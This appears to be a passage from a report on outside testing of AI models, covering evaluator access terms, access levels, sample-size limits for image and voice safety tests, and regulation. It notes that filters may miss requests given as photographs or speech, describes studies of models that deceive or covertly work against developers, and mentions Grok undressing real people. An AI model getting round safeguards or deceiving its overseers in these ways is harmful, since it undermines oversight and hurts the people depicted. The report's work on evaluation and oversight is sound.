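| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Access close to an employee's; publishes without approval, subject to narrow redactions |
| SecureBio, at Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | More limited access; needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers | Six people for four months; selected models, some unreleased; two public reports |
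| METR, at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Saved versions of the model and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; selected models, some unreleased; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Model internals during training | Results mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

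OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a voice filter fails once in fifty attempts, for example, Apollo would have to run its own test or ask OpenAI to confirm the figure before publishing it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

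OpenAI's terms fall short of what its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Mother Jones points out that OpenAI can choose which of its staff some assessors speak to, and thezvi's commentary adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Still, four months is far longer than a week, and both Apollo and Transluce will see some models that the public cannot use.

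Money can compromise an evaluator too. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays Accenture for the work and already ran a joint business group with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Financial auditing has had the same problem. Brundage and colleagues note that the energy company Enron, which collapsed in a fraud scandal, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Reporting a serious problem would have put both incomes at risk.

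### Tests of pictures, voices and video

None of the subjects in the table is specifically the generation of pictures, voices or video, though METR's remit at Anthropic is broad enough to include them. Outsiders have mostly tested these modalities under a separate arrangement, as red teamers recruited for one product. OpenAI's system cards for GPT-4's image input, GPT-4o, Sora and GPT-Live all describe outside red teaming. OpenAI learned from this testing that GPT-4o could start speaking in a tester's own voice. The cards describe individual faults well but rarely give the number of attempts testers made.

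Google's Genie 4 page mentioned only internal safety tests and gave no results. Anthropic's Claude accepts pictures, but the outside work on Anthropic's models that Charnock and colleagues cite covered topics such as deception and the filters meant to block dangerous requests. Readers of these documents can learn a fair amount about whether outsiders found a model deceptive, but much less about whether they tried the same questions with a photograph attached.

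People who test a new image model before its public release may do so for commercial reasons. Before OpenAI released its image generator Images 2.6 on 4 November 2026, the photo editor Picsart and the AI content platforms fal and Higgsfield tested it, according to Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026). Such companies are well placed to notice that a brand's mascot changes colour between frames, but they have less reason to check whether someone could animate a photograph of a classmate in a humiliating way. OpenAI may also have used safety testers, but this list of early users is not evidence that it did.

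Many tests of dangerous knowledge ask a model written questions and grade its written answers. A model might pass because it declines to explain how to grow a dangerous microbe. But someone trying to grow one may already have written instructions and need to know why the last batch failed. If the model accepts images, they could photograph the dish and ask. A written test cannot measure that help, because the useful information is in the photograph and the person may not know how to describe it.

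How well safeguards work can also depend on the form of a request. A filter that reads typed text may miss the same words handwritten on a page or spoken aloud. Suppose a product blocks 99 per cent of dangerous requests when users type them, but only 80 per cent when they photograph them. Testers who used only text would find that one request in a hundred gets through, but anyone who discovered the difference would use photographs and succeed one time in five.

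Testers could measure this by giving the model each request as text, as a picture of the text, and as speech. For questions that depend on seeing something, they could compare answers with and without the image, as the MMMU paper did. A written test can also overstate the danger, because a model that knows the theory of a dangerous procedure may misread the photograph and give useless advice.

Tests of dangerous knowledge don't measure the main risks of generated pictures and voices. A model could score zero on every weapons test and still imitate a grandson's voice convincingly, because doing so requires no knowledge of biology or hacking.

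### Model access, information and time

Developers control several kinds of access separately. Charnock and colleagues distinguish what testers can do with the model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have to test it. They divide model access into four levels. The last column of the table applies those levels to a model that makes pictures or speech.

| Model access | What the tester can do | What it adds for pictures or speech |
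|---|---|---|
| None before release | Use the public product after launch | Nothing about a withheld modality |
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs, perhaps with filters off or without refusal training | Shows whether the model or a filter stopped a picture |
| Grey-box | See what the filters decided and some internal values; fine-tune on their own examples | Shows whether a little extra training brings back a suppressed ability |
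| White-box | Read and change the model's internals; fine-tune however they like | May reveal an ability that no prompt had brought out |

A tester who has black-box access and can turn the filters off can tell whether a model is unable to produce something or the filters are blocking it, which users of DALL·E 2, GPT-4o and Genie 3 could not. If a request returns nothing with the filters on and a picture with them off, the model can draw it. The developer can allow this test without showing anyone the weights.

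Deeper access can also reduce the number of tests needed. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and a tester who can read those probabilities can work out how likely a particular reply is, even if it would appear only once in ten thousand attempts. With black-box access, the same tester would have to collect tens of thousands of replies. Testers of Sora or Voice Engine would not get this shortcut in the same form, because those systems produce output by refining random noise, not by choosing words from a list. Time and a high usage allowance therefore matter even more when testing such models.

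A company can share information about its training data, product setup, internal tests and safeguards. Charnock and colleagues describe minimal, substantial and comprehensive disclosure for each. For internal tests, minimal disclosure means the company only asserts what it found. Substantial disclosure adds the method, sample size and margin of error, and comprehensive disclosure also includes the full reports and red-teaming transcripts. OpenAI published safety percentages for GPT-4's image refusals and Sora 2's filters without sample sizes, so its system cards omit part of what substantial disclosure would include. For training data, substantial disclosure includes how often dangerous topics appear in each modality. A tester could then learn whether a model had seen many laboratory photographs or only read about laboratories.

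How much time testers have limits how well they can use what else they are given. In one to three weeks they can try simple prompts, existing tests and basic red teaming, but they usually can't design a new method or repeat a test that went wrong. A tester who receives a thousand pages of internal reports on Monday and has to finish on Friday will hardly use them. But during a longer trial the developer may keep changing the model, so the version that outsiders spent a month testing may differ from the one it releases.

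Charnock and colleagues combine model access, information and time into three Access Levels. AL1 gives evaluators black-box access and minimal information, AL2 grey-box access and substantial information, and AL3 white-box access and comprehensive information. Evaluators get at least 20 business days under AL1 and AL2, and more under AL3. Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and AL2 for large capability increases, and think leading companies could already provide AL2. In January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model. Goodfire's work on the internals of OpenAI's models may come close, depending on what OpenAI lets it change and report.

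The levels are useful for comparing vague promises. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's offer of "deep access", which could describe AL1 or any level above it. However, the levels don't specify which modalities a tester may use, so a company could grant AL3 access to a model with its image output switched off.

### When the system gets in the way

Even testers with generous terms run into technical problems. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators complain of "crushingly low rate limits" and of interface faults that appear only after a test has run for hours. The largest and slowest models sometimes time out. Developers introduce new settings without warning, or update a model halfway through an evaluation. When their servers are overloaded, some switch to a weaker model, or to one that stores its numbers less precisely to save computing power,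 without telling the tester.

Some of these problems distort results as well as delaying them. Suppose a tester requests 1,000 videos, 100 requests time out, and 9 of the remaining 900 videos are harmful. The apparent rate of harmful videos is 1 per cent. But long and complicated requests are more likely to time out, and they may be more likely to produce harmful videos. If a tenth of the missing videos would have been harmful, the true rate is 1.9 per cent.

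An unannounced change of model is particularly hard to detect when the model makes pictures. The same prompt usually gives a different picture each time, so one worse picture doesn't show that the model has changed. A tester can repeat a fixed set of prompts every morning and look for a change in the average result, but this uses up part of a small allowance. Companies also often decline to rule out training on the test questions. If they do train on them, a later model may pass the test because it has seen the questions, and the tester has to write new ones.

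### Three thousand clean tests

Suppose testers make 3,000 pictures with an unreleased image generator, the model doesn't change during the trial, and none of the pictures is harmful. By the 3/*n* rule for trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its users were creating about four billion images a week, a figure repeated in CIOL's *OpenAI Images 2.6 Brings GIF Creation and 50% Faster Generation* (2026). At that volume, a failure rate of 0.1 per cent would mean about four million harmful pictures a week.

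| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate that fits | Failures a week among 4 billion images |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 40 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 4 million |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 40,000 |
| 12 million | 0.000025% | 1,000 |

The last column gives an upper limit, and the real number could be zero. The limit is also calculated as if any request could cause the failure. If only requests with a photograph of a real person can cause it, and one request in a hundred includes one, 3,000 tests with such photographs and no failures would lower the limit from four million to 40,000. The tests must also resemble real use. A tester who sent 3,000 harmless requests for birthday cards would learn almost nothing about how well the filter stops people who try to get around it.

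Splitting a trial weakens it. If testers divide 3,000 attempts equally among 30 languages, each language gets 100 attempts and a ceiling of about 3 per cent. If the developer changes the model halfway through, each version gets 1,500 attempts and a ceiling of 0.2 per cent.

OpenAI says the fast version of Images 2.6 can make a picture in as little as six seconds. At that speed, making 3,000 pictures one after another would take five hours, and making 12 million would take more than two years. A developer could finish much sooner by running many requests at once, but someone would still have to judge the results. At ten seconds a picture, checking 12 million would take one person about 17 years of full-time work. Testers would have to use a program to find suspicious pictures, then measure how many it missed.

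No invited trial is likely to reach such numbers. Small trials are good at finding common faults, and three harmful pictures in the first twenty attempts would be an important finding. But small trials cannot show that a fault is rare enough for a product used hundreds of millions of times a day.

### How open testing should be

Developers generally favour managed access, in which they choose the testers and set the terms. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside experts help validate its safety claims and protect against blind spots. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Trusted evaluators can study this information and publish their evidence and reasoned conclusions without disclosing everything they saw.

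This argument is especially strong for pictures and voices. Evaluators most need a version of an image editor without refusals or filters, but anyone who had it could readily use it to undress people in photographs, and nobody could recall a leaked copy. Privacy matters too. The best test data would be the real photographs and recordings that customers have uploaded, and those customers did not agree to let outsiders look at them. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who see how a filter works could misuse or leak ways to bypass it, and that those who work for several companies could carry secrets between them.

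Researchers who want deeper access reply that these risks are manageable. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let outsiders run advanced tests through a controlled interface, or it can invite them on site. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that testers who see only inputs and outputs can't reliably find hidden flaws or ways around a model's safeguards. Shayne Longpre and colleagues have argued that outsiders bring expertise and methods a company lacks. A company that chooses all its own testers is unlikely to include those whose findings would embarrass it most.

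These researchers also want legal protection. Someone who tests a filter properly has to ask for forbidden things, which can break the terms of use, and they can lose their accounts for it. Brundage and colleagues recommend "safe harbors" to protect good-faith research that follows established practice. They compare this with penetration testing, in which companies let skilled attackers probe their computer networks. Where making a sexual image of a child is a crime whatever the purpose, a promise from the developer would not be enough, and testers would need a legal exemption. A safe harbor would also not help people who can't reach the model, so it would have protected critics of Grok but would not have let anyone test Imagen.

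Others hold that only broad release reveals how people will use a model. Invited testers are few, know the company is watching, and try what they can think of. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make test results informative beyond the test settings. The public made several of the most useful discoveries about multimodal products, including that DALL·E 2 added hidden words to prompts and that programs could remove Sora 2's watermark. Releasing a model also ends the developer's control over who may criticise it. Sora's invited artists objected to that control when they leaked their access.

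Finding a system's faults through public release can harm people who never agreed to take part. The public learned how readily Grok would undress people in pictures because users did it to real women and children, and deleting the pictures later did not undo the harm. The case for broad release is much stronger when failure harms only the user. Nobody suffers much if a Genie world loses a trail of paint, so Google could have let the public find that fault in August 2025. For voice copying and edited photographs of real people, it makes more sense to first let independent testers try the system without its filters, then publish the failure rates, and then widen access in steps.

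### Codes, statutes and pledges

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models is the most specific about outside testing. According to Charnock and colleagues, developers who sign it should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time, with at least 20 business days considered appropriate for most evaluations. They interpret the code as setting AL1 as the minimum and calling for evaluators to get versions of the model with the fewest safeguards, but acknowledge that other interpretations are possible. The evaluators who had a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about a quarter of the 20 days.

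The code could apply to a modality that a developer has switched off. If a company sells a model in Europe with its image output disabled, evaluators with the least restricted version might be able to turn the output on. But the code concerns large-scale dangers, which Charnock and colleagues take to be chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A cloned voice that spreads political lies might count as manipulation, but a fake nude of a private person probably would not. The AI Act, on which the code rests, mainly regulates models that companies put on the EU market, so a developer that publishes clips and has no plans for a European launch can argue that neither the Act nor the code applies. The EU's ban on AI-made intimate imagery covers selling and using systems that make it, but does not require a developer to let anyone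 test a system it has only announced.

California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models, took effect in January 2026. As enacted, it requires developers to publish a report when they deploy a new model, including the kinds of output the model supports. Large developers must also describe how far outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks, but they don't have to use any. Sharing a model mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment, so a company can announce a voice feature and show it to red teamers without publishing the report.

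SB 53 covers only models trained with an enormous amount of computing power, so a specialised voice or video model may fall below the threshold. It also defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, which leaves out most misuse of people's likenesses. However, large developers must send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, so officials may learn about an unreleased model before the public does.

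In November 2026, California also sued OpenAI over conduct inside the company, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reports. That attack grew out of an evaluation rather than a product launch, so a developer may still face legal action over a model it has not released.

The American government has relied on promises. At the end of September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary pledge at the White House to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR. Companies can meet the pledge in very different ways. OpenAI presented its four November assessments as support for it, although they gave assessors less than the employee-like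 access that Altman had promised in September.

The embedded evaluators are the most likely of these outsiders to encounter an ability before its release, because some of them work with unreleased models. Whether they test it depends on the scope they agreed with the company. For example, Apollo could receive an unreleased model that imitates voices but spend its four months on the agreed question of whether the model deceives its developers. Transluce could not publish its results on a model that OpenAI used only internally, even if OpenAI had already shown the public what it could do.
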